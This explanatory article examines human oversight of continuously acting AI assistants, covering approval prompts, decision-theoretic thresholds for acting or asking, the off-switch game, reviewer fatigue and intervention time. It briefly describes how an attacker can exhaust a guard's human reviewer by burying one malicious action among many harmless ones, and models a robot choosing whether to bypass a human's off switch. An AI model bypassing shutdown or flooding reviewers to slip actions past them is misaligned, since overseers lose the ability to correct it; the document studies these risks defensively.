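# Human oversight of AI assistants that act continuously in real time

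## How continuous assistants work and why their steps cannot all be reviewed

Human oversight of an AI system consists of the arrangements that let people notice, understand and change what the system does. An ordinary chatbot's interface provides much of this oversight, because the system answers a request and then does nothing until the person types again. During 2026, several companies released or previewed assistants that run continuously. Some take in sound and video all the time and may speak at any moment. Others run in the background for days, reading mail and calendars and taking actions while their owner does something else.

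People cannot check every step a continuous assistant takes before it has an effect, so they need other ways to control it. The standard is effective human control, meaning that a person can actually notice, understand and change what the assistant does in time to make a difference. A stop button does not meet this standard if someone presses it ten minutes after the assistant has sent the wrong email.

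### Turn-based and continuous designs

A turn-based assistant acts only after the user has sent a complete message. According to *Interaction Models*, a technical post that the AI company Thinking Machines published in May 2026, the model cannot perceive what the user is doing while they type or speak. Once the model starts generating its answer, it takes in nothing new until it finishes or the user interrupts it.

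Most voice assistants only appear to work continuously. Engineers build them by adding software to a turn-based model, including a voice-activity detector, which estimates from the sound when the user has finished speaking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), ChatGPT's earlier voice mode relied on silence for this, so it could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn and start talking at the wrong moment. The detector also can't respond to what the user does silently. In an example from Thinking Machines, a user asks one of these systems to count push-ups, and it might reply "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because the user doesn't speak again.

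Turns are clumsy, but they are useful for oversight. When a turn ends, the model stops, and the person can look at its output before deciding what to do next. However, a turn-based assistant with access to tools can take hundreds of actions after a single message, and turns don't guarantee a pause between those actions.

A continuous assistant perceives continuously and can speak or act at any moment, without waiting for the user to finish a turn. For speech, this requires a full-duplex system, which can send and receive signals at the same time, like a telephone rather than a walkie-talkie.

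### The Thinking Machines interaction model

Thinking Machines trained its model from scratch for this purpose. The user's device cuts the stream of sound, video and text into 200-millisecond slices and sends each one to the server as a separate request. The server appends each slice to a single growing sequence in its graphics processors' memory, so it doesn't have to set up the session again for every slice. Light processing layers convert the sound and small patches of the image into a form the main network can process. The network then produces 200 milliseconds of text and audio, and the next slice of input arrives.

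Input and output are interleaved in a single sequence with no fixed turn boundaries, and silence, overlapping speech and interruptions all remain in the model's context as information. No separate component manages the dialogue, so the model has to track from the stream whether a speaker is thinking, giving up their turn, correcting a mistake or inviting a reply.

This makes interjections possible, which are things the assistant says or shows, unasked, while the user is busy. The cue can be spoken, as when a user has told the model to interrupt "when I say something wrong", or visual, as when a user has asked to hear about a bug as soon as it appears in the code on screen. In both cases the user gives one standing instruction and the model then decides when to interrupt, so the user agrees to a kind of interruption without having seen any particular one.

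A model that has to respond within a fifth of a second cannot reason at length, so the company split the work between two models. When a task needs more thought, the interaction model hands it to a background model, along with the full conversation so far. The background model reasons, plans and uses tools while the interaction model keeps talking, answering follow-up questions and taking new input. The background model sends back results as they become ready, and the interaction model mentions them when they fit what the user is doing.

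The person in charge can hear only the voice part of the system, while a background model does most of the work. That model can change a file while the person and the voice discuss the next agenda item, and the conversation may give no sign of the change.

Other developers use much the same arrangement. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents Gander, an openly released system from the Chinese company Tencent and several universities. Its "Cerebellum" predicts in every slice whether to listen or speak. When there is a task, it calls a "Brain" and passes along the text so far, speech transcripts and video frames. The Brain can be an existing general-purpose agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, with no special training, so a developer can attach a stronger agent without retraining the part that talks. OpenAI's GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT's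 voice feature since July 2026, also delegates deeper work to a separate model.

In May, the Thinking Machines design still had difficulty with very long sessions because sound and video quickly fill the model's context. The company's larger models were also too slow to serve this way. Thinking Machines planned a limited research preview in the following months and a wider release later in 2026.

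### Counting the steps

A continuous assistant that works in 200-millisecond slices goes through 9,000 of them in half an hour. In each slice, it can speak, stay quiet or start a task. A turn-based assistant that receives fifteen messages in the same half hour has fifteen such opportunities.

At two seconds per slice, a reviewer would need five hours to check half an hour of assistance. Most slices contain only silence, which few people would want to review, although a missing warning can also be a mistake. But even if only one slice in a hundred begins something a person might care about, such as a remark, an edit or a message, that leaves 90 events, or one every twenty seconds. Judging each one for ten seconds would take up fifteen of the thirty minutes, when the person is supposed to be doing something else.

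The exact slice length hardly matters, since even one slice a second would leave 1,800 openings in half an hour. A much lower rate of consequential events would help, but that rate depends far more on how the assistant behaves and what its owner allows it to do than on the slice length.

Besides volume, speed also makes oversight difficult. Intervention time is the time from the start of a wrong action until a person has noticed, understood and stopped it. If that takes three seconds, fifteen more slices go by while the background model keeps working.

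### Always-on agents

Always-on agents, another family of continuous assistants, make little use of live conversation. They work on mail, calendars, files and purchases without a fresh request for each job. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), such an agent spends most of its time asleep, though it seems always on to the user. When an event wakes it, it completes a task, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each period awake a run.

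Five parts surround the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The event inbox receives the events that start a run. Unlike a chatbot, these agents can be started by a scheduled task, an automatic notice from another web service or the end of a background job, as well as by a user's message. If every source called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Anthropic therefore recommends that each source write its events to a durable list, from which a worker process picks them up.

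An agent that is idle most of the day has far fewer chances to act than one that processes five slices of input a second, so the number of steps to review is less of a problem. But its owner may be absent when it does act. If an incoming email starts a run at three in the morning, the owner did not ask for that run and is not watching it.

OpenAI calls its continuous assistants dots, and its launch page, *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026), describes them as "always-on agents". According to the September entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, and the user connects the apps and defines what the dot may do on its own. At launch, only some subscribers to the more expensive plans could have one. By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots had reached the Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide and were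 on by default for Enterprise accounts. In one example on that page, a dot can notice unprompted that a recently bought television now costs $300 less and check the shop's price-match policy, but it needs the user's approval to start the refund request. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the user also approves every purchase.

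Meta's Muse does similar work. Keverenge describes it as free in the markets where Meta offers it, and able to watch eBay listings or flag emails that the user may have missed. Since November, people have also been able to speak to it from an Apple Watch or a watch running Google's Wear OS, according to TechRadar's *Meta launches Muse AI agent for Apple Watch and Android Wear OS*. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler tested both Muse and dots. Siegler (2026), *Profoundly Proactive*, describes how the agents monitor the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, decide what to prompt the user about, and sometimes propose actions. Siegler adds that many early adopters already let their agents complete certain tasks automatically in the background. This is one enthusiast's impression, without figures, but it suggests that some owners no longer require their agents to ask before acting.

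Anthropic's Claude Duet handles an inbox, a calendar and follow-ups, and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, "waits for your ok when it matters". In October 2026 it was a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States. At the end of that month, *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026) still told readers to join a waitlist first.

The phrase "when it matters" leaves open what matters and who decides. In the sample conversation on Anthropic's page, a café owner needs a health permit. Duet fills in the county's form and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee, in a request that expires after eight minutes. Once the owner has paid, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. The sample doesn't show the owner approving that message. Probably no owner would object, and an assistant that asked about it would be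 tiresome. But someone had to decide that the fee mattered and the message did not, and an owner with a supplier visit on the 6th might have decided otherwise.

### An assistant in a meeting

In an example that combines both families, a project manager holds a half-hour video call with two colleagues and a customer about a product launch. An assistant hears the call and sees the shared screen. It can edit the launch plan, which everyone on the call has open, and send messages in the manager's name.

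Twelve minutes into the meeting, the customer says, "So, the fourteenth, then." The customer is asking a question, but the assistant changes the launch date in the plan, and its background model emails the printing firm to move the brochure delivery. The manager is busy answering the customer and is looking at the people in the meeting rather than at the document.

Much of this is close to what companies already sell. Since September, OpenAI has offered a plugin that takes meeting notes. According to the November entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can invite a dot to collaborate on shared pages. Keverenge reports that OpenAI is working on dots that take notes, answer questions privately and start follow-ups during the meeting. Vision is less developed. In November, GPT-Live still could not handle live video or a shared screen, and ChatGPT relied on an older voice model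 for both.

### Three ways to oversee, and three levers

The manager could have overseen the assistant through approval prompts, each a request to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. A prompt about the email would have stopped it from being sent, provided that the manager read the prompt. But reading it means breaking off mid-sentence in front of a customer, and a manager who does not want to do that has every reason to click "allow" without reading.

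Alternatively, the manager could let the assistant act without asking, watch its actions on screen as they happen, and stop any that look wrong. This takes less attention per action, but it works only when the manager can intervene before the action does its damage. An email is sent in about a second, so a manager who is watching would learn of a mistaken one promptly but too late to stop it.

A manager who reviews the assistant's work afterwards doesn't have to check anything during the call. When it ends, the manager reads a record of what the assistant did and fixes any mistakes. The launch plan is easy to correct, but the printer may already have rescheduled the job.

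People can combine the three. They might approve anything that spends money, watch edits to a shared document and check the filing once a week. How well any combination works depends on three factors that designers and users can adjust.

- **Timing** is the choice of when the assistant speaks, asks or acts. It could hold its question until the manager has finished answering the customer, or hold the email until the call is over.
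- **Deference** is the assistant's holding back an action in order to ask, wait for or obey the person. A more deferential assistant sends more actions to the manager for approval, and drops a task at once when the manager tells it to stop.
- **Undo** means restoring the state that existed before an action. The plan's old date can come back in full. The email cannot, and there the assistant can offer only a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a second email with a correction and an apology.

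Timing, undo and deference affect one another. Holding every outgoing message for a minute is a change in timing, but it also gives the manager something close to undo, because they can cancel a message before it goes out. Good undo reduces the need for deference, since there is little reason to ask about an edit that one click can reverse. But unlimited deference leads to bad timing. An assistant that asked about all 90 events in the half hour would interrupt the manager every twenty seconds.

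The assistant in the meeting could therefore reasonably change the date in the plan straight away and mark the change for everyone to see. But whether it should send the email, ask first or wait for the next sentence depends on how likely it is that the customer meant the fourteenth as a decision, and on how much harm a wrong message to the printer would do compared with an interruption.

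## Decision theory: when an assistant should act, ask or wait

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines the chance that the customer meant the fourteenth and the harm of a mistaken email in one calculation. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

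Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied decision theory to software that offers help unasked. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software may start an action or take over a task. Horvitz, a computer scientist, listed twelve principles for such systems. Some are general advice, such as automating only what adds real value and behaving courteously. Most of the others deal with uncertainty. The system should estimate what the user wants and how busy they are, weigh the likely benefits and harms of acting on that estimate, and ask when a question would settle an important doubt. It should also let the user start or stop it directly, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and attempt less when it is less sure.

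Horvitz tried the principles in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook mail software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week. In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud and listened for answers such as "yeah" or "go away".

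### The threshold for acting

The user either has a goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes with four utilities. Only two differences between them matter. The benefit is how much better off a user who has the goal is if the system acts than if it does nothing. The harm is how much worse off a user who does not have the goal is if the system acts anyway. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, acting beats doing nothing when

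*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm,

which rearranges to

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit).

Suppose the manager gains 10 if the assistant moves the brochure delivery promptly and loses 40 if it moves the delivery by mistake. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. The threshold for acting is 40/50, or 0.80. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.7 should not contact the printer, even though it is probably right about the date.

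Horvitz expected the utilities to shift with the user's attention. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. If the harm rises to 90, the threshold rises to 0.90. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant doesn't help, and if the benefit of helping doubles to 20, the threshold falls to 0.67.

### Asking and waiting

The utility of asking also depends on whether the user has the goal. Asking is usually a little worse than just helping if they do, and usually much better than acting by mistake if they don't. These utilities produce two thresholds for the probability that the user has the goal. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

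Suppose answering a question takes attention that the manager values at 2, and the manager always answers correctly. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 2/10, or 0.20, where 10 is the benefit of a correct action. Asking is better than acting when the chance of a mistake, 1 − *p*, is above 2/40, or 0.05, where 40 is the harm from a mistake. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.95, which is most of the range.

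The range in which the assistant should ask narrows if the manager is in mid-sentence with a customer. If the loss from interrupting is 6 (experiments on interruption have measured the real losses), the assistant should ask only when the probability is between 0.60 and 0.85. At 8, the range disappears and the single threshold of 0.80 returns. The assistant therefore asks a busier manager fewer questions but also takes more actions without approval. At a probability of 0.9, for example, it asks when the loss is 2 and acts when the loss is 6. This is worrying because a busy manager is also less likely to catch the mistake.

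Waiting can be better than acting or asking. Horvitz timed how long several users read a message before opening the scheduling service. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so he had LookOut delay its offers according to message length. In the meeting, if the assistant waited ten seconds, the customer might say something that settled the question, and the assistant would not have to distract the manager. Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, widens the choice to acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining.

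Recent work has given language models a way to decide when to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate what the user might want, list the possible answers to a question, and calculate how much each answer would improve its final choice. The model asked only if the expected improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. Across four kinds of task, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, where a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold.

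A later paper, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of the value-of-information rule with eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It measured the burden on users' attention by counting questions and adding penalties for ones that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. The rule burdened users slightly more than letting the agent ask freely (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale). A simple cap of one to three questions reduced the burden to 13.7, but the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7. Unlike the rule, a cap doesn't depend on how well the model estimates what it doesn't know.

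### What undo does to the threshold

If the assistant instead moves the delivery through the printer's website, the manager can restore the old date. The loss from a mistake that the manager notices and reverses is then 5 instead of 40, and most of that 5 is trouble and delay. The threshold for acting drops from 0.80 to 5/15, or 0.33, so the assistant may act on a guess that is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

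But if the manager notices only half the mistakes, half cause a harm of 5 and half still cause the full 40. The expected harm is then 22.5, and the threshold goes back up to 22.5/32.5, or 0.69.

| Situation | Expected harm | Act above, if asking is not possible | Ask between, if a question costs 2 and the answer is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.95 |
| Undo, every mistake noticed | 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 and 0.60 |
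| Undo, half the mistakes noticed | 22.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 and 0.91 |

A lower threshold means more wrong actions. Across 100 occasions of this kind, with accurate probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no option to ask, an assistant with a threshold of 0.80 acts on 20 and gets 2 wrong. With a threshold of 0.33, it acts on 67 and gets 22 wrong. If the manager catches and reverses every mistake, the lower threshold still raises the total value from 100 to about 333, because the assistant also takes far more useful actions.

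If the manager catches only half, the same 22 mistakes lose 500 and the useful actions gain 444, so the manager would be better off with an assistant that never acted. An assistant that accounted for the missed mistakes and used the 0.69 threshold would still have a net gain of about 154. An undo button is dangerous when the assistant lowers its threshold on the assumption that someone is checking. In this example, the manager has to catch 70% of the mistakes before an assistant that acts at 0.33 does as well as one with no undo.

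### The off-switch game

In Horvitz's model, the user answers correctly when the system asks. Other researchers have studied how far an assistant should defer to someone who may judge badly. Their work grew out of a more drastic worry, that a capable machine might have no reason to let a person turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering a single action. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether the action is good for them. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

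Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 6, because the human allows the action only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision, and when waiting has no downside, extra information cannot make a choice worse on average.

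The argument needs a robot in doubt and a competent human. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, μ is its best estimate of the action's value, *s* measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the choice favoured by the robot's estimate. Deference becomes more attractive as the robot's doubt grows and less attractive as the human becomes more erratic. Designers can't simply increase the robot's doubt, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful.

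*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human different error rates for good and bad actions, so the model can represent a realistic supervisor. Suppose good actions add 6 to the expected value and bad ones subtract 4, so that acting at once is worth 2 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6. If the person stops only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate in one experiment on whether people catch an agent's mistakes, and never stops a good one, waiting is worth 6 − 0.864 × 4, or about 2.5. That is about half a point better than acting at once, without counting the burden of asking. If the person also refuses one good action in ten, waiting is worth about 1.9 and the robot does better by not asking.

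The result is even worse in the printer example, where asking carries a penalty of 2. With a perfect judge, the assistant should ask at any probability between 0.20 and 0.95. With the 13.6% judge, asking is never the best choice. If a person approves nearly everything, their answer provides little information about the action, so asking them is much the same as acting, but with an interruption. An approval prompt is worth having only if the person's answer depends on what the action would do.

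Even a careful person can lack the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows whether their operating system is the old or new version, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). All four combinations are equally likely.

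If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that this problem disappears if either side can tell the other everything it has observed. In the example, if the assistant also tells the user which version the code is for, the payoff rises to 2, the maximum. But they also found cases in which letting the two sides exchange only a little information made the assistant defer less.

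### Attention as a limited stock

So far, each question has carried its own fixed penalty. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each question partly uses up. In its model, a guard program scores the risk of each action a coding agent proposes, then either lets the action run or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

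A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the floor at about the 65th request. The half-hour meeting contained 90 events that a manager might care about. If a manager with this capacity had to approve all of them, they would let through four out of five of the bad ones among the last 25 or so.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, mostly hard cases, and varied the share that the guard sent to the reviewer. Dangerous actions run unreviewed if the guard sends too few, but the reviewer tires and approves them if it sends too many. With a capacity of 25, the best share was 64%, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share was 72%, and 22% got through, compared with 39% under full review. These rates are high because the guard was weak on such hard cases, and Turan defends the shape of the curve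 rather than the specific rates.

An attacker can deliberately exhaust the reviewer's capacity by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When a guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until the attacker added about 100.

Turan's result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and not from observations of people. If the reviewer tired more slowly, the best share to review would be closer to 100%. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated expert's performance improves at first and then declines. The paper's system learned to take the expert's workload into account, and on image-classification tasks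 it beat methods that assume constant human accuracy. This is evidence that planning for fatigue helps if real fatigue resembles the simulation, but it doesn't show how fast real people tire of approval prompts.

If attention does become depleted, a question takes up time and also makes later answers less reliable. If that raises the penalty for asking about the printer from 2 to 6, the assistant should ask only between 0.60 and 0.85, just as if the manager were busy.

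### Testing the assumptions

All these rules depend on a calibrated probability, meaning that about 70% of the cases an assistant rates at 70% should turn out as predicted. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models, since superseded, judge whether their own solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%, while Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%. These predictions measure confidence in the work rather than in what the user wants, but both kinds of confidence enter the calculation in the same way. An assistant that reports 0.73 exceeds the 0.69 threshold, but if the true probability is 0.35, each such action loses about 11 points on average.

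Rescaling the estimates only partly solves the problem. Kaddour and colleagues could bring GPT's average estimates almost perfectly into line with its results, but given one success and one failure, the model rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After rescaling, such a model would give nearly every task a probability of about 35%, so an assistant that used a probability threshold to decide when to act would act on nearly everything or nearly nothing.

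Training seems to help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an assistant would need to do to stop itself halfway.

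Even a calibrated probability covers only the possibilities the system has considered. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that mixed-initiative systems regulate action within a task description that may be incomplete. The assistant in the meeting might be right to assign a probability of 0.9 to the fourteenth but fail to account for the printer's charge for every change.

The utilities are no more certain. If the harm of a mistaken email could be anywhere from 20 to 80, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds, which at least leaves the decision to the person who bears the consequences. Newer systems often leave it to the developer. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) predicts each option's chance of success, burden of interaction and risk of a critical error, then combines them with a formula fixed in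 advance. Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, and the cautious one called 45 safe while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. *Ask Less, Ask Better* assigns a value to attention only as an illustration. It reports task scores separately from demands on attention because users value their attention differently and nobody knows by how much beforehand.

The rules also treat each decision separately, but an assistant's decisions are connected. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be right all clear the 0.80 threshold, yet the chance that all twenty are right is only 36% if they are independent. If they are not independent, multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, imagine two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplication gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both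 steps succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In the simulated household, they found that success at one step went with success at the next, so multiplying underestimated the agent's reliability. They also point out that two situations with equal risk may differ in how easily someone can still recover. A supervisor needs to know how much stepping in now would improve the outcome.

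Questions from several agents can also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share a person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask the person for it, or work on other parts of the job. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, since the answer may arrive while it works. Which question the person should take first depends on everything else that is waiting, so scoring each agent separately does not give the best order. On 864 small synthetic cases, a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other cut total cost by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

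Finally, the person has to answer in time. In the off-switch game, waiting does no harm. But if an action lapses when nobody answers, deferring to a perfect judge beats acting only if the judge answers in time in more than a third of cases. The judge who catches 13.6% of bad actions would have to answer in time in more than 79% of cases.

Delays also grow suddenly as requests become more frequent. *SARC* (2026) treats requests for human review as a queue. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random and one person takes an average of ten seconds to review each. The average wait is about 10 seconds when a request arrives every 20 seconds on average, but 100 seconds when one arrives every 11 seconds. This assumes the reviewer does nothing else, which isn't possible for the manager in the meeting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model, assumes perfect reviewers and identifies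 fatigue as the obvious omission, since a backlog could make answers worse as well as later.

When actions arrive faster than reviewers can check them, *SARC* gives four options: add reviewers, send them fewer actions, block a whole class of actions, or refuse any action nobody has reviewed. Refusal works for the printer's email, which can wait, but much less well when an assistant has spotted a fraudulent payment, because the money leaves the account if the owner doesn't answer.

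## What a person needs in order to step in: models of supervision and legal tests

Designers choose what an assistant does when its owner stays silent, and engineers have studied that choice since the 1970s in work on supervisory control, in which a computer runs a task while a person checks on it from time to time and gives it new commands. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined supervisory control in remote-controlled undersea vehicles that search for objects and recover them. They set out ten levels of automation, ranging from the person doing the whole job to the computer deciding whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

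### Approval and veto

Three levels in the middle of the scale cover most of what continuous assistants do. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and carries it out unless the person stops it. At level 7, it acts and then must report what it did. A draft book chapter by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, calls level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception".

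If the person doesn't respond, an assistant at level 5 takes no action, but at level 6 it goes ahead. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 actions, 90 good and 10 bad, to a person who always judges correctly but responds in time to only 40% of each kind. If the assistant needs approval, it carries out 36 good actions and no bad ones. If it can act unless vetoed, it carries out all 90 good actions and 6 bad ones. Using the printer figures, a benefit of 10 for each good action and a harm of 40 for each bad one, the net benefit is 360 with approval and 660 with a veto. The two would be equal if each bad action did 90 of harm, nine times the benefit of a good one. If the harm is greater than that, the assistant should wait for approval.

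A veto's usefulness depends on how much time the person has to use it. In Sheridan and Verplank's wording, the computer at level 6 informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. A later version of the scale, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, gives the person only a restricted time to object.

In its semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot missile system required an operator to approve each launch. In its automatic mode, which crews typically used, the operator had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to Cummings and colleagues, problems in the automatic mode are believed, but not proven, to have led to these incidents. The radar could show false targets when batteries stood close together, and 15 seconds was too short to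 both rule out a false target and establish whether a real aircraft was friendly. The Army also admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training and that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack, which is a third of the Patriot window. A legal minimum can rule out the worst designs, but a system that meets it may still give the operator too little time to check anything.

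Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also thought a single level was too crude to describe a whole system. They divided a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The assistant in the meeting could listen to everything and work out the dates by itself, while every outgoing message still needed the manager's approval.

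Automating the early functions can still make the later decision harder. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary results from two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users found the detailed display too much work, but felt the more automated, graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem. A manager who sees only "Move brochure delivery to the 14th?" is in a similar position, because the assistant has already interpreted the customer's remark and the prompt omits it.

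### Why monitoring is hard

At levels 6 and 7, the person becomes a monitor. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people do this job badly and that automation makes them worse at it. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators. Those tasks usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

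A supervisor's attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

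If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, no person can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the operator needs to follow the details, the computer has to work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, even when that is less efficient.

Taking over is also difficult for someone who has only been watching. Skills fade without practice, and knowledge of the current situation takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone monitoring an automated system who must act at once has very little of this knowledge. The manager who looks up from the customer to find three unfamiliar changes in the launch plan is in much the same position.

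Bainbridge concluded that people can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds in between, operators can gain some time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

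The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies of trained operators, whose main job was to watch one plant. Owners of AI assistants are in a worse position because they have less training and are usually busy with something else. But they also have an advantage, because many office mistakes can be reversed, unlike a reactor accident.

Supervising several systems at once adds to a person's workload. In a missile-control simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators gave only high-level instructions, yet their performance and their understanding of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Air traffic studies found a similar limit. The missile result can't be used to estimate how many AI agents one person can oversee, but it gives reason to doubt that automating the details removes the limit.

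### A time budget for stopping an agent

Bainbridge's rule compares how long a person needs to stop a process with how long the process can run before it does lasting damage. The intervention time is the total time it takes for the person to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene and give the command, and for the system to halt. Human control is effective only if the intervention time is shorter than the time until the damage is permanent.

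In an invented example, an owner asks an agent to tidy an inbox, and the agent starts permanently deleting messages the owner wants to keep, at two a second. The owner needs 25 seconds to notice, 15 to understand, 5 to decide, and 10 to find the stop control and press it. The agent then takes another 5 seconds to finish its current batch. The stop control works, but by then 60 seconds have passed and the agent has deleted 120 emails.

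The table shows the effect of each design change on its own. The seconds are illustrative.

| Design change | Part it shortens | Total | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 s | 120 |
| An alert when the agent deletes unusually fast | Notice, from 25 s to 5 s | 40 s | 80 |
| A display of what the agent is deleting and why | Understand, from 15 s to 5 s | 50 s | 100 |
| A pause that the owner can lift without losing work | Decide, from 5 s to 1 s | 56 s | 112 |
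| A stop control on the phone's lock screen | Give the command, from 10 s to 2 s | 52 s | 104 |
| Smaller batches | Halt, from 5 s to 1 s | 56 s | 112 |
| All five | All | 14 s | 28 |

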